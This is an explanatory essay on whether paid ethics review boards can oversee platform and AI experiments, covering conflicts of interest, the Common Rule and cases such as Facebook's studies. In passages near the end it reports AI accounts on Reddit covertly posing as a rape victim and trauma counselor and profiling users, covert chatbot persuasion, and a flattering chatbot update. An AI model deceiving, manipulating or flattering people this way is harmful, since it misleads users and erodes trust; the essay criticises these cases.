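A board must also respond when an approved study goes wrong. Copernicus, a commercial board that later became part of WCG, oversaw a large safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek for the drug maker Aventis. The doctor who enrolled the most patients, 407, later went to prison for fraud. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, listed signs that should have alerted anyone who looked. The doctor's clinic had forged a signature on consent forms, reported no side effects in its first 300 patients, and enrolled patients while the office was closed for lunch.

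In February 2002 a monitor who had visited the clinic telephoned Copernicus, the review board, and urged it to protect the patients. Stupak said that Copernicus did nothing, and that the fraud was discovered only through a routine FDA audit. Copernicus's chief executive, Sharon Hill Price, said she never received the message, according to Applied Clinical Trials. But she acknowledged that the board had received 83 notices of violations in the trial without telling the FDA, and that the number had not alarmed the company at the time.

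Reporting the clinic would have endangered a paying client's main safety trial, so payment is a plausible explanation for the board's inaction, but not the only one. The company Aventis hired to monitor the trial didn't alert the FDA either, and the FDA approved Ketek in 2004 after finding the fraud. The university committees that oversaw Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial also failed to act on trouble, and no drug company was paying them for their reviews. Perhaps boards of all kinds are bad at following up after approval.

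### Boards with ties to their clients

The 2025 Times investigation that Swissinfo republished found a closer connection between WCG and a client than payment. Novo Holdings, the parent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG in late 2019, and two of its officials joined WCG's corporate board. Novo Nordisk chose WCG to review 17 trials from 2012 until the investment and at least 46 in the six years or so after it, an increase from about two a year to about eight.

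The increase does not prove that Novo Nordisk was rewarding its parent's investment. The company was testing semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, against one condition after another, so it probably had more trials that needed review. Commercial boards were also gaining business from drug companies generally. The Times did not report how many Novo Nordisk trials went to other boards, so we cannot tell whether WCG's share rose unusually fast. The number of trials also does not show whether WCG reviewed them leniently, and the reviews are confidential.

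But the investment does add to the conflict, because an ordinary client can only threaten to leave, while Novo Nordisk's parent is one of WCG's owners. WCG would not discuss its clients. In a 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied having a conflict of interest and said its business interests were separate from its ethics reviews. Novo Nordisk said it expects its partners to meet strict regulatory and ethical standards. Advarra has similar ties. It reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in the portfolio of a company owned by Blackstone, which is also an investor in Advarra. Advarra said Blackstone had never tried to influence a review.

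Both firms also sell other services to the companies they review. WCG now earns more from helping drug companies run trials, for instance by designing them and finding volunteers, than from reviewing them. In the same filing, it warned investors that regulators might claim this combination compromised its decisions. A platform could likewise hire a board's parent company for consulting or data work. If the board then refused an experiment, it would put that work at risk as well as its review fees. US law restricts the other services that accountants can sell to the companies they audit, but the federal rules on review boards have no equivalent.

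In the investigation, four former Advarra employees also described being pushed to process consent forms more quickly, and three of them described quotas. One said that people who fell short got a warning and that people who did well could get a bonus. Advarra denied having quotas or paying bonuses for speed. If the former employees are right, this matters because patients learn the risks from the consent form. But they were talking about staff who edit forms, and the Times did not claim that board members had quotas for their votes. Salaried university staff can also face pressure to clear a backlog.

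In another trial that Advarra approved, genetic tests had shown that 274 volunteers were predisposed to brain injuries if they took the drug, but the plan was not to tell them. Two of them died. Advarra pointed out that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same plan. Its decision may have been wrong, but the other panels' approval makes it harder to attribute the decision to the client's payments.

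### Changing who pays the inspector

These cases fit the critics' theory, but each has other possible explanations. A proper test would change how reviewers are chosen and paid, keep everything else the same, and see whether their judgments changed. Nobody has done this with ethics boards. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

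Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Everyone involved considered the reports unreliable, even though the rules contained sensible safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one would often have cost more, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

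The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
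- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many false readings sat just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the same people behaved differently when their incentives changed. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

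This is the strongest evidence for the critics' argument, but it does not show which part of the new system produced the results. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together and argue that they depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee but no checks could pocket the extra money or take a bribe, while one who faced checks but still needed factories to hire him would have some reason to stay lenient.

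Ethics review is also harder to check than a pollution audit. A second engineer can test whether a pollution reading is accurate, but no instrument can measure whether a board was right to approve a test of a chatbot's personality. The nearest equivalent to a surprise check would be to send boards fake studies with serious flaws, as the GAO did. The factories in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Paying a platform's board from a common fund would remove one reason for leniency, but without surprise checks and penalties, the gain would probably be smaller than it was there.

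### Paid privacy seals

Technology companies have bought a form of outside approval before. From the late 1990s, websites could pay an organization called TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices and then display its seal. The FTC endorsed such programs in 1999 as an alternative to regulation. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal indicated a trustworthy site, using safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for junk mail, unwanted advertising programs and other hazards. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

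Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained when he compared only complex sites, which have more ways to fail. He thought bad sites had more reason to seek a seal, and that TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none had required a member to change anything.

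TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings when Edelman first published them. It said that 12% of applicants never earned the seal, that all the others had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last objection has some force, because TRUSTe judged whether a site followed its own privacy policy, and a site could do that while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. But many users probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe. When a platform announces ethics approval, users might likewise assume that the board considered more than it did.

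Later events support Edelman's doubts about TRUSTe's checks. The FTC charged in 2014 that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company each year and had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. It said the missed recertifications were fewer than 10% of the total in that period, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Certified companies had little reason to complain about a missed recertification, and their users had no way to notice one.

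TRUSTe was a nonprofit until 2008, and Edelman's list of certified sites dates from January 2006, so the profit motive cannot explain what he found. In the 2006 debate, then, Emanuel was right that tax status is a poor guide to quality, and Lemmens and Elliott were right that the problem is who pays.

Client payment did not make every seal unreliable, though. BBBOnLine, a rival program, also charged the websites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, yet only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. That rate is lower than among uncertified sites, although three sites are too few to be sure of the difference. BBBOnLine vetted applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did, but it was slow, and it later closed to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined. A platform that wanted a strict ethics board could find one, but the board might struggle to stay in business.

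### Depending on a few large clients

Western IRB's founder convincingly answered the charge that the board depended on its clients by pointing out how many it had. In 2006 Bowen counted 148 academic and other institutions and more than 400 companies, foundations and research contractors. Few could have hurt it much by leaving. A board that specialized in platforms would have far fewer clients, because only a handful of companies run experiments on that scale.

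Credit ratings offer some evidence for this objection. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them, but some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the issuer seemed to have more business at stake. Ratings are not ethics reviews, and the study was not an experiment, but the critics would predict this pattern.

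An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that one board reviews only drug trials and another reviews only platform experiments, and make these assumptions:

- Each platform sends its board 5,000 tests a year and pays $1,000 for each, or $5 million in total. The fee is close to the $1,105 that an independent board quoted to the Institute for Progress for a simple study.
- The platform board has four such clients. The drug board has 400 clients that pay $50,000 each. Both boards therefore earn $20 million a year.
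- Each board makes a profit of $2 million, and can't cut its costs in the first year after a client leaves.
- Refusing a study that a client badly wants adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the client leaves.

| | Drug board | Platform board |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from one client | 0.25% | 25% |
| Result for the year if one client leaves | Profit of $1.95 million | Loss of $3 million |
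| Average cost of one refusal | $2,500 | $250,000 |

The last row is 5% of a client's yearly payments. The platform board earns $1,000 for reviewing the test whether it approves or refuses, but refusing costs it an average of $250,000, or 250 times the fee. It would have a financial reason to refuse only if approving cost it at least as much on average, for example through a 5% chance of a scandal that lost it $5 million. Most questionable experiments would carry a much smaller risk, since the public would never hear of them.

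The 5% figure is a guess, and it could be too low. A drug company that leaves one board must find another before it can enroll patients, but a platform could leave and go without review. The example also exaggerates the contrast, because drug boards' clients vary in size. Novo Nordisk, with 46 trials at WCG, was surely a more valuable client than most.

A large firm such as WCG or Advarra would be less likely than a new board to be ruined by losing a platform's business. If it earned $200 million from other work, a platform paying it $5 million would provide only about 2.4% of its income. But refusing the platform would still cost the firm $250,000 on average, and the manager responsible for technology clients would feel the loss much more than the company as a whole.

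A platform that hired a board voluntarily would presumably want the public to trust its experiments, and a board that never refused anything would do little to build that trust. The platform therefore has some reason to tolerate refusals, and would have more if outsiders could see how often the board refused and why. TRUSTe kept its clients for years even though, in Edelman's data, sites with its seal were if anything less trustworthy than sites without it.

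A contract could reduce the pressure if the platform paid a fixed sum in advance for several years of review, whatever the board decided, and gave up the right to end the contract because of a refusal. New York's attorney general obtained something similar from the credit rating agencies in 2008, when they agreed to require payment up front for their ratings. In the example, a refusal would then cost the board almost nothing at first. The board would still want the platform to renew, so the pressure would return as the contract neared its end.

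## Whether clinical research standards fit platform experiments

A board needs criteria for judging an experiment even if it has no fear of losing its client. WCG and Advarra work mainly from federal rules for medical and academic research, and they would probably apply the same rules to a platform's experiments unless the contract set out others. Those rules deal fairly well with the people in an experiment, but badly with everyone else and with what the company does after the experiment ends.

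### What a board must find before it approves a study

The eCFR has the current text of the Common Rule. Under it, a board may approve a study only if it finds that:

- The design is sound and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk.
- The remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.
- The researchers choose participants fairly.
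- The researchers will obtain and record informed consent, unless the board waives it.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will watch the data for signs of harm and protect participants' privacy.
- The study has extra safeguards if any of the participants are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, as children are.

Platforms rarely ask users before an A/B test, so the consent waiver matters most. A board can grant one only if the study meets all of these conditions:

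- It poses no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses information that identifies people, the researchers could not practicably do it without identifying them.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The researchers will tell participants about the study afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Researchers often misread the word "practicably". CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, tells its researchers that they have to show that the research itself would be impracticable without a waiver of consent, not that consent would be difficult to get. One question about rights and welfare in Emory IRB's *Waiver of Consent* is whether participants would generally object if they knew of the waiver and its purpose.

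Some research is exempt from these criteria, including studies of "benign behavioral interventions". One of the rule's examples is having people play an online game. The interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, with no likely lasting damage, and the researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The exemption applies only to adults who agree to the intervention beforehand. If the researchers want to mislead them, they must also have agreed in advance to being misled or kept unaware. Ordinary users do not agree to anything so specific when they accept the terms of service, so an A/B test on them would not meet this condition even if it were brief and harmless.

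The exemption also covers only information that people provide through spoken or written responses or recordings, which may not include a log of how long they scrolled. A company could more easily use the exemption with volunteers, such as those OpenAI has promised to recruit for some early testing. The Common Rule exempts taste tests of wholesome food but has no equivalent exemption for testing a website's new navigation menu.

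### Three experiments under these rules

Facebook's emotional contagion study was research because it tested a general claim about human emotion. A board would probably have called it minimal risk, since people have gloomy and cheerful weeks on social media all the time and Facebook only left out some of their friends' posts. That judgment is harder to make for a user who was already close to a breakdown. The definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of daily life but doesn't specify whose daily life, and a careful board would have asked Facebook how it would notice such a user.

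The waiver of consent is harder to justify. Full disclosure would have spoiled the study, but Facebook could have asked for volunteers who agreed to unspecified changes to their feeds within the next year. It would easily have found enough among its hundreds of millions of users, although volunteers may differ from other people. A board might also have doubted that users would accept the waiver if they knew about it, and the outcry in 2014 later suggested that many would not. Under the rules, the board could still have granted one, probably on condition that Facebook told the participants afterwards, but it could not have considered what Facebook might do with the results, such as showing more emotional posts if they kept people on the site.

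Suppose a platform changes how it ranks posts, hoping people will stay longer, and tests the change on 1% of its users for a month. This is probably not research in the legal sense, because the company wants to decide whether to launch the change rather than to produce general knowledge, so review under the Common Rule would end there.

If the company's contract sent the test to the board anyway, the board would have to compare its risks with those of daily life. A few extra minutes a day on an app look trivial by that measure. But the platform has shaped its users' daily lives, so the more intrusive the product is, the easier it is for the next test to count as minimal risk. A company whose feed already keeps people up at night, for example, could argue that a slightly more engaging feed adds nothing unusual.

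A company could have more trouble showing that an experiment has enough benefit. A board may weigh benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge, but not the company's revenue. If the only expected result is that people spend more time on the app, a strict board could find that even a small risk outweighs the benefit, while a lenient one could count learning what users like as useful knowledge.

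The company could recruit volunteers here too, though people who know they are being timed may behave differently. A board that accepted this could waive consent, but it could not weigh the effects of launching the change to all the platform's users, which would be the whole purpose of the test.

In the last case, a chatbot's makers test a warmer, more agreeable manner on several million people. If the aim is to decide whether to launch it, as it was with OpenAI's flattering update, the test again falls outside the definition of research. A company that planned from the start to publish a general finding about how people respond to warmth would be doing research, even if the same test also guided a launch.

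A friendlier tone is harmless for most people. But the trial that WCG reviewed for OpenAI found that heavy users ended the month lonelier and more dependent. A model that encourages impulsive acts could also be dangerous for someone in a crisis. A board can waive consent only for a study that poses no more than minimal risk to its participants, so a low average risk should not be enough. The board could ask the company to exclude people who show signs of distress or dependence, or to get their consent.

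The ordinary approval criteria would be most useful here because they require a sound design and, where appropriate, monitoring for harm. A board applying them should have sent back OpenAI's plan for testing GPT-4o, which had no measure of flattery. But the board could not have considered how years of using agreeable chatbots might affect the way people handle disagreement with each other.

### Harm outside the experiment

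Two parts of the rule limit what a board can consider. The better known bars boards from counting "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The restriction is sensible. Without it, a board could block a study of prison sentences, for example, simply because its members disliked the policies that the findings might support.

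The Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subjects research, tells review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Academic researchers usually publish their findings and leave others to decide whether to use them, but a platform makes that decision itself, often within days of a test. The launch is hardly long-range, but it applies what the company learned, so a board that followed the rule literally would ignore it. The rule is also lopsided, because a board can count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor, much of which lies in how people will use it, but can't count the harm the same use might do.

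The other restriction is that the approval criteria mention only risks "to subjects". A subject is, roughly, someone the researchers study by interacting with them or by obtaining private information that identifies them. If an experiment changes an election result, the sentence about long-range effects isn't relevant, because the harm doesn't come from applying any knowledge. But the losing candidate's supporters aren't subjects unless they were in the experiment. The same goes for the family of someone who becomes attached to a chatbot, or an online group whose members stop trusting each other.

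The Common Rule recognizes people who are not research subjects in one place. Once a study is under way, boards must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". A board could therefore report a harm to non-subjects that it had no duty to consider before approving the study.

### Tiny effects on millions of people

The Common Rule defines minimal risk by the likelihood and size of the harm, which boards normally judge for the individual participant. A study's size therefore doesn't affect whether it qualifies as minimal risk, even though a larger study with the same individual risk would probably harm more people.

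Suppose that users' distress follows a bell curve, and that the 2.28% or so of users who are more than two standard deviations above the average are severely distressed. If a new feed raises everyone's distress by 0.02 standard deviations, the size of the largest effect on word use in the Facebook study, the severely distressed share rises to about 2.39%. Each user's risk of severe distress therefore goes up by roughly 1 in 900.

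| People who get the new feed | Extra people severely distressed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 |
| 39,000 | 43 |
| 10 million | 11,000 |

The Facebook study measured words, not distress, so these numbers don't show how many people it harmed. But each person faces the same risk in all three rows, so a board can't classify the largest test as more than minimal risk while accepting the smallest.

A review board could instead object to the size of the test, because researchers may not expose people to unnecessary risk. By the standard formula, a company needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Adding people beyond that number mostly adds risk. This objection is weaker when the company wants to detect smaller effects, because it then needs a larger test. Detecting an effect of 0.001 standard deviations, the smallest in the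 Facebook study, takes nearly 16 million people in each group.

An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations might mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 1% of people moved by two standard deviations and nobody else moved. In a group of 155,000, about the size of each group in the Facebook experiment, that 1% would be 1,550 people. Boards should ask companies to report the effects on the worst-affected users as well as the average effect.

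Hidden persuasion by chatbots raises the same difficulty. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this version had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points.

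Kalla concludes that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. This is reassuring for individual users, but if a company ran the covert version on 10 million people and the effect held, about 100,000 of them would give a different answer. A board would reasonably classify the experiment as minimal risk to participants, and its possible effect on politics would be outside the board's remit.

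### Minors

Federal research rules are in some ways strictest for children. HHS applies its rules on children to research it conducts or funds, so a platform's board would apply them only if the company agreed. The exemption for benign interventions does not cover children. For a minimal-risk study, researchers normally need a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it, although a board can waive both under the same conditions that let it waive adult consent.

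If a study poses more than minimal risk, a board can approve it for children only if it might directly benefit them, or if the risk is only slightly above minimal and the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition they have. Any other study above minimal risk has to go to the Secretary of HHS, who must consult experts and invite public comment. An experiment with a feed designed to increase time spent would be unlikely to meet either test, so a board that judged the risk to teenagers to be more than minimal would have to exclude them.

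The first judgment matters because calling the same test minimal risk would let the company include teenagers without telling them or their parents. The company could instead exclude accounts registered to people under 18, but some teenagers give a false age. And if it tests the new feed only on adults before launching it to everyone, teenagers will get a product that hasn't been tested on them. A board following the Common Rule has no say over that launch.

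### The Facebook voting experiment

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US midterm elections, Facebook ran an experiment that may have affected people outside it. Researchers randomly assigned about 61 million adult users to three groups. One group saw a message that it was Election Day, another saw the message with pictures of friends who had voted, and the third saw no message. The results, published in *Nature* in 2012, suggested that the messages had produced about 340,000 extra votes. Adam Kramer, who later ran the emotional contagion study, was a co-author.

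Unlike the emotional study, this one had a university board's approval. James Fowler of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) applied for it in July 2010 and later shared the paperwork with Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence. In *Experiments in Social Media*, Walsh (2019) lists the arguments for waiving consent, which the board accepted: the study posed minimal risk, users had already given Facebook the right to run such studies, asking so many people would be extremely costly, and asking might change how they behaved.

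Walsh finds only the last argument reasonable, since a user who knows that researchers are studying turnout may well vote because of it. He thinks Facebook's terms were far too general for any board to approve as consent. He also thinks asking for consent need not be a burden, since websites get people to agree to cookies with one click. On CHOP's reading of the rule, the burden of asking would not have been the right test anyway.

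Walsh's main criticism is that the application named loss of confidentiality as the primary concern and did not treat a changed election result as a risk. Two seats in the Vermont House of Representatives were each decided by a single vote that day, and a Democratic woman beat a Republican man in both races. He argues that if Facebook's users in Vermont were younger and more female than the state's voters, the extra turnout could have given the Democrats one or two more votes.

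The arithmetic is plausible. Walsh puts the extra votes at around 0.5% of all those cast. In a district with 1,500 voters, that would be seven or eight people, and if they split 60–40, the margin would move by one or two votes. But the turnout and split in this example are invented, and nobody can rerun the election to check whether the experiment changed the result. Ordinary get-out-the-vote campaigns have similar side effects and need no ethics approval. The researchers chose the groups at random and did not aim to help either party.

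Walsh's complaint is better directed at the Common Rule than at the UCSD board. The rule's criteria mention risks to subjects, and the risk to the people who saw the message was tiny. A board could have followed the rule faithfully and approved the experiment without discussing Vermont.

The waiver's condition about telling people afterwards did not achieve much either. In the application, Fowler promised to report aggregate results in scientific journals, on Facebook's blog and in the media. The paper became one of the most cited in *Nature* that year and 85 news outlets covered it, but most of the 61 million participants probably never learned they had been in an experiment. Walsh suggests that the board might have required Facebook to email every participant and to balance the sample so that it favored neither side. The email, at least, would have cost Facebook very little.

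### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich case shows a different weakness, because the ethics committee raised sensible objections and the researchers went ahead regardless. In April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee received a proposal for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. It called one of them, which involved AI agents in online forums, "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

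From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a mark called a delta to any reply that shifts their view. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply:

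- A generic reply, based only on the member's post.
- A personalized reply, which also used the member's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Another AI model had guessed these from up to 100 of the member's earlier posts and comments.
- A reply from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers had to drop posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. Generic replies won a delta 17% of the time and personalized ones 18%, compared with about 3% for human comments. Guessing members' personal details therefore seems to have added little or nothing, although it was among the most intrusive parts of the study.

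The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told members in late April. Their post, *META* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, lists some of the identities the AI assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It also alleges that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without going back to the committee. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

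The university at first told the moderators that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It also said that the project gave important insights, the risks were minimal, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators published this reply, and the criticism grew. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), disagreed that deceiving people in online communities was low risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell lab on online communities, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people.

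Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. It also told reporters that its committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, although the researchers' draft had said the committee approved the study.

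According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. That position is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator.

Most of these failures came from a lack of authority. If the Zurich committee had been able to reject a study or a change of plan, as an American board can, it could have required the researchers to follow Reddit's rules, and the experiment could not have gone ahead in secret.

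In a 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, explained how she would have judged the Reddit study. Her conditions for skipping consent resemble the Common Rule's: the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and participants learn the truth afterwards and can withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils.

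Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have foreseen it. A drug trial's board knows what is in the pill, whereas a board that approves a chatbot test is approving instructions, and nobody can read in advance everything the chatbot will write. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment before it was posted, yet they let the therapist comments through. A board overseeing such a test would need to see samples of the output and check again while the test was running.

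The claim that no other method would work is also doubtful. Kalla studied covert persuasion with a purpose-built chatbot, without entering someone else's forum. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Neither method exactly reproduces an unsuspecting member's reaction, but a board could fairly ask whether that difference justified deceiving people about rape.

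American boards had some guidance on communities. In 2013 the federal advisory committee SACHRP said that the Belmont Report's principles apply fully to internet research. It advised researchers to follow a site's terms when deciding what information to treat as private, and to consider a community's stated norms as well, even though these are not technically binding. HHS still publishes this advice, but it is not a rule, and it covers the profiling better than the deception.

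### Writing different criteria

A platform and its board don't have to use the Common Rule. Where no law requires review, a contract can set whatever criteria the two sides agree on, and a statute could set them for everyone. Walsh has made three recommendations for experiments on social media. Boards should consider a study's effects on society, review the transfer of data from past experiments, and make researchers tell participants directly about the study and its results. A code that combined two of these with Hurst's conditions and closed the other gaps in the Common Rule might look like this:

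1. The board reviews any test that is meant to change users' moods, beliefs, spending or time on the product, or is likely to. It doesn't matter whether the company calls the test research.
2. The board judges the launch as well as the test, and rejects any version that would be unacceptable if every user got it.
3. Foreseeable harm to people outside the test counts, including harm to voters and online communities.
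4. The company estimates the risk to its most vulnerable users and the total number of people likely to be harmed. It enrolls no more people than the test needs.
5. The company's profit does not count as a benefit.
6. If a group on the platform has its own moderators, the company gets their permission before testing anything on its members that breaks the group's rules.
7. The company tells participants directly when the test ends, and lets them withdraw their data.

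Headline tests would not need review under this code, except perhaps those meant to frighten or anger readers. The board would review the feed-ranking test, and the company would have to explain how users would benefit from spending longer on the app. The voting experiment would probably have gone ahead with a balanced sample and an email to each participant. A test like the one in Zurich would have ended when the moderators refused permission, which they said they would have done.

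The code has drawbacks. Board members are not election forecasters, and asking them to consider effects on society invites them to block tests whose results they would dislike politically. The Common Rule's restriction was meant to prevent this. Limiting the third clause to effects that the company could foresee from the test or the planned launch would reduce the problem but not remove it. Moderators could also use their veto to stop research that might embarrass them. A user in several reviewed tests a month might soon ignore the notices, so a single monthly message might work better.

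Companies would resist the clause on profit most, since many tests exist only to raise revenue. A softer version would let profit justify only trivial risks, such as a slightly more annoying advertisement. Even this version would require more than the Common Rule does of a company whose tests do not count as research.

A contract also lets each company choose its own code, so a company could omit any clause that would stop its most profitable tests. A statute would prevent that, although lawmakers might make its scope too narrow. The DETOUR Act, a US bill that Congress has not passed, would require review only for behavioral research on users of very large services.

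## Whether an outside board could keep up and see enough

Strict criteria and veto power would not help a platform's board if tests came too fast for it to review or if the worrying ones never reached it. The number of tests is probably the easier problem to solve.

### How many experiments companies run

Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, according to Meyer's chapter in the handbook edited by Selinger and colleagues. Recent figures are mostly higher. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users. It cites public figures including about 100,000 a year at Microsoft (2025) and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta (2024).

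In 2022 Google ran 13,280 experiments on live search traffic and made 4,725 launches, according to its own published counts, which the marketing agency Resoneo repeats in *Google leak*. That is about 36 experiments and 13 launches a day for a single product. Companies decide for themselves what counts as an experiment, so these totals are not really comparable between companies.

Sigerson and colleagues say tests typically last from three days to three months, and cite a 2019 survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Social media companies sometimes finish in under a week, while travel sites need longer because people rarely book trips.

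### How much work review would take

If a platform runs 10,000 experiments a year, spending three hours reviewing each one would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time reviewers working 1,800 hours a year. Much of that time would go to tests of button colors and headlines.

A board could instead write rules that clear routine tests automatically. Suppose the rules clear 9,500, a single reviewer reads 400, and a panel of five people discusses the other 100:

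| Type of review | Tests | Reviewer-hours per test | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by written rules | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Panel of five, two hours each | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,200 |

The review work would take little more than one full-time job, and each panel member would spend 200 hours a year on it, or about four hours a week. For 100,000 tests in the same proportions, the board would need about 12 full-time staff, which a company the size of Microsoft could easily afford. The proportions are guesses, but they would have to be far off for staffing to become the obstacle.

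Delay matters more. Commercial boards can take three weeks to approve a drug study, and most A/B tests would be over by then. Only 500 tests a year would have to wait, about two each working day, but many of them would matter to the company, since a change that affects how people feel or how long they stay may also earn money. A board could read the plan while engineers built the test, though, and a panel that met twice a week could probably answer within a few days.

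The main weakness is that no reviewer reads 9,500 of the tests. Somebody has to decide whether each one fits the rules, and by default it would be the engineer who wants to run it or a colleague, as it was with Facebook's research leads. If they wrongly cleared 1% of these tests, 95 that needed review would go ahead without it, almost as many as the panel would see all year.

Software could do some of the screening. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025), a set of slides by two Meta engineers, describes how the company scores advertising experiments for risk and automatically blocks some before they start. The failures the slides list are mispredictions, outages and measurement errors, which mainly hurt the business, but a board could add checks for harm to users. The board could also have a language model read all 10,000 plans before the tests ran, though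 the model would miss any problem that an engineer's description left out.

### What a test plan leaves out

The board in a drug trial has two advantages that a platform's board would lack. The protocol fixes what patients will receive, and the sponsor must return to the board before changing it. When the sponsor later applies to sell the drug, the FDA examines the results and may notice harm that the board missed.

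Some platform tests change while they run. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that keeps learning from the people in the test, so users may see something different in the third week even if no engineer has changed it. Teams also revise big changes, such as a new interface, in the middle of a long test. In advertising, the platform's software determines who sees which version. "The advertiser doesn't know, but the machine knows," the marketing researcher Yann Cornil says in Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims*.

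Some drug trials also adjust doses as they go, following rules the sponsor has written into the protocol. A platform's board could similarly approve limits, such as the most notifications an algorithm may send in a day, and then check samples of what users received.

Users are also in many tests at once. Meyer's chapter reports that a Bing user was in about fifteen on any given day and a Facebook user in about ten. Those figures are more than a decade old, and Meta now runs thousands of advertising experiments at the same time. Fifteen tests make 105 possible pairs. A board could reasonably approve one test that sends more notifications late at night and another that makes the feed harder to put down, without knowing that some people would get both. Drug trials often avoid this problem by turning away patients who are already in another trial.

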